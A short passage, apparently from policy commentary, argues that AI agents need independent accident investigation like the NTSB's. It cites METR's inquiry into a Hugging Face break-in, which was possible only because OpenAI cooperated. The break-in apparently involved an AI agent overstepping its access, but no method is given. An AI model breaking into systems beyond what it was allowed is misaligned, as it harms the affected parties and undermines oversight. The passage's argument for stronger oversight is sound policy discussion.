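Independent accident investigation would also work well for AI agents, but nobody has set it up for them. After a crash, the NTSB can demand records from a carmaker and publish its findings even if the company objects. METR, by contrast, was able to investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI cooperated.
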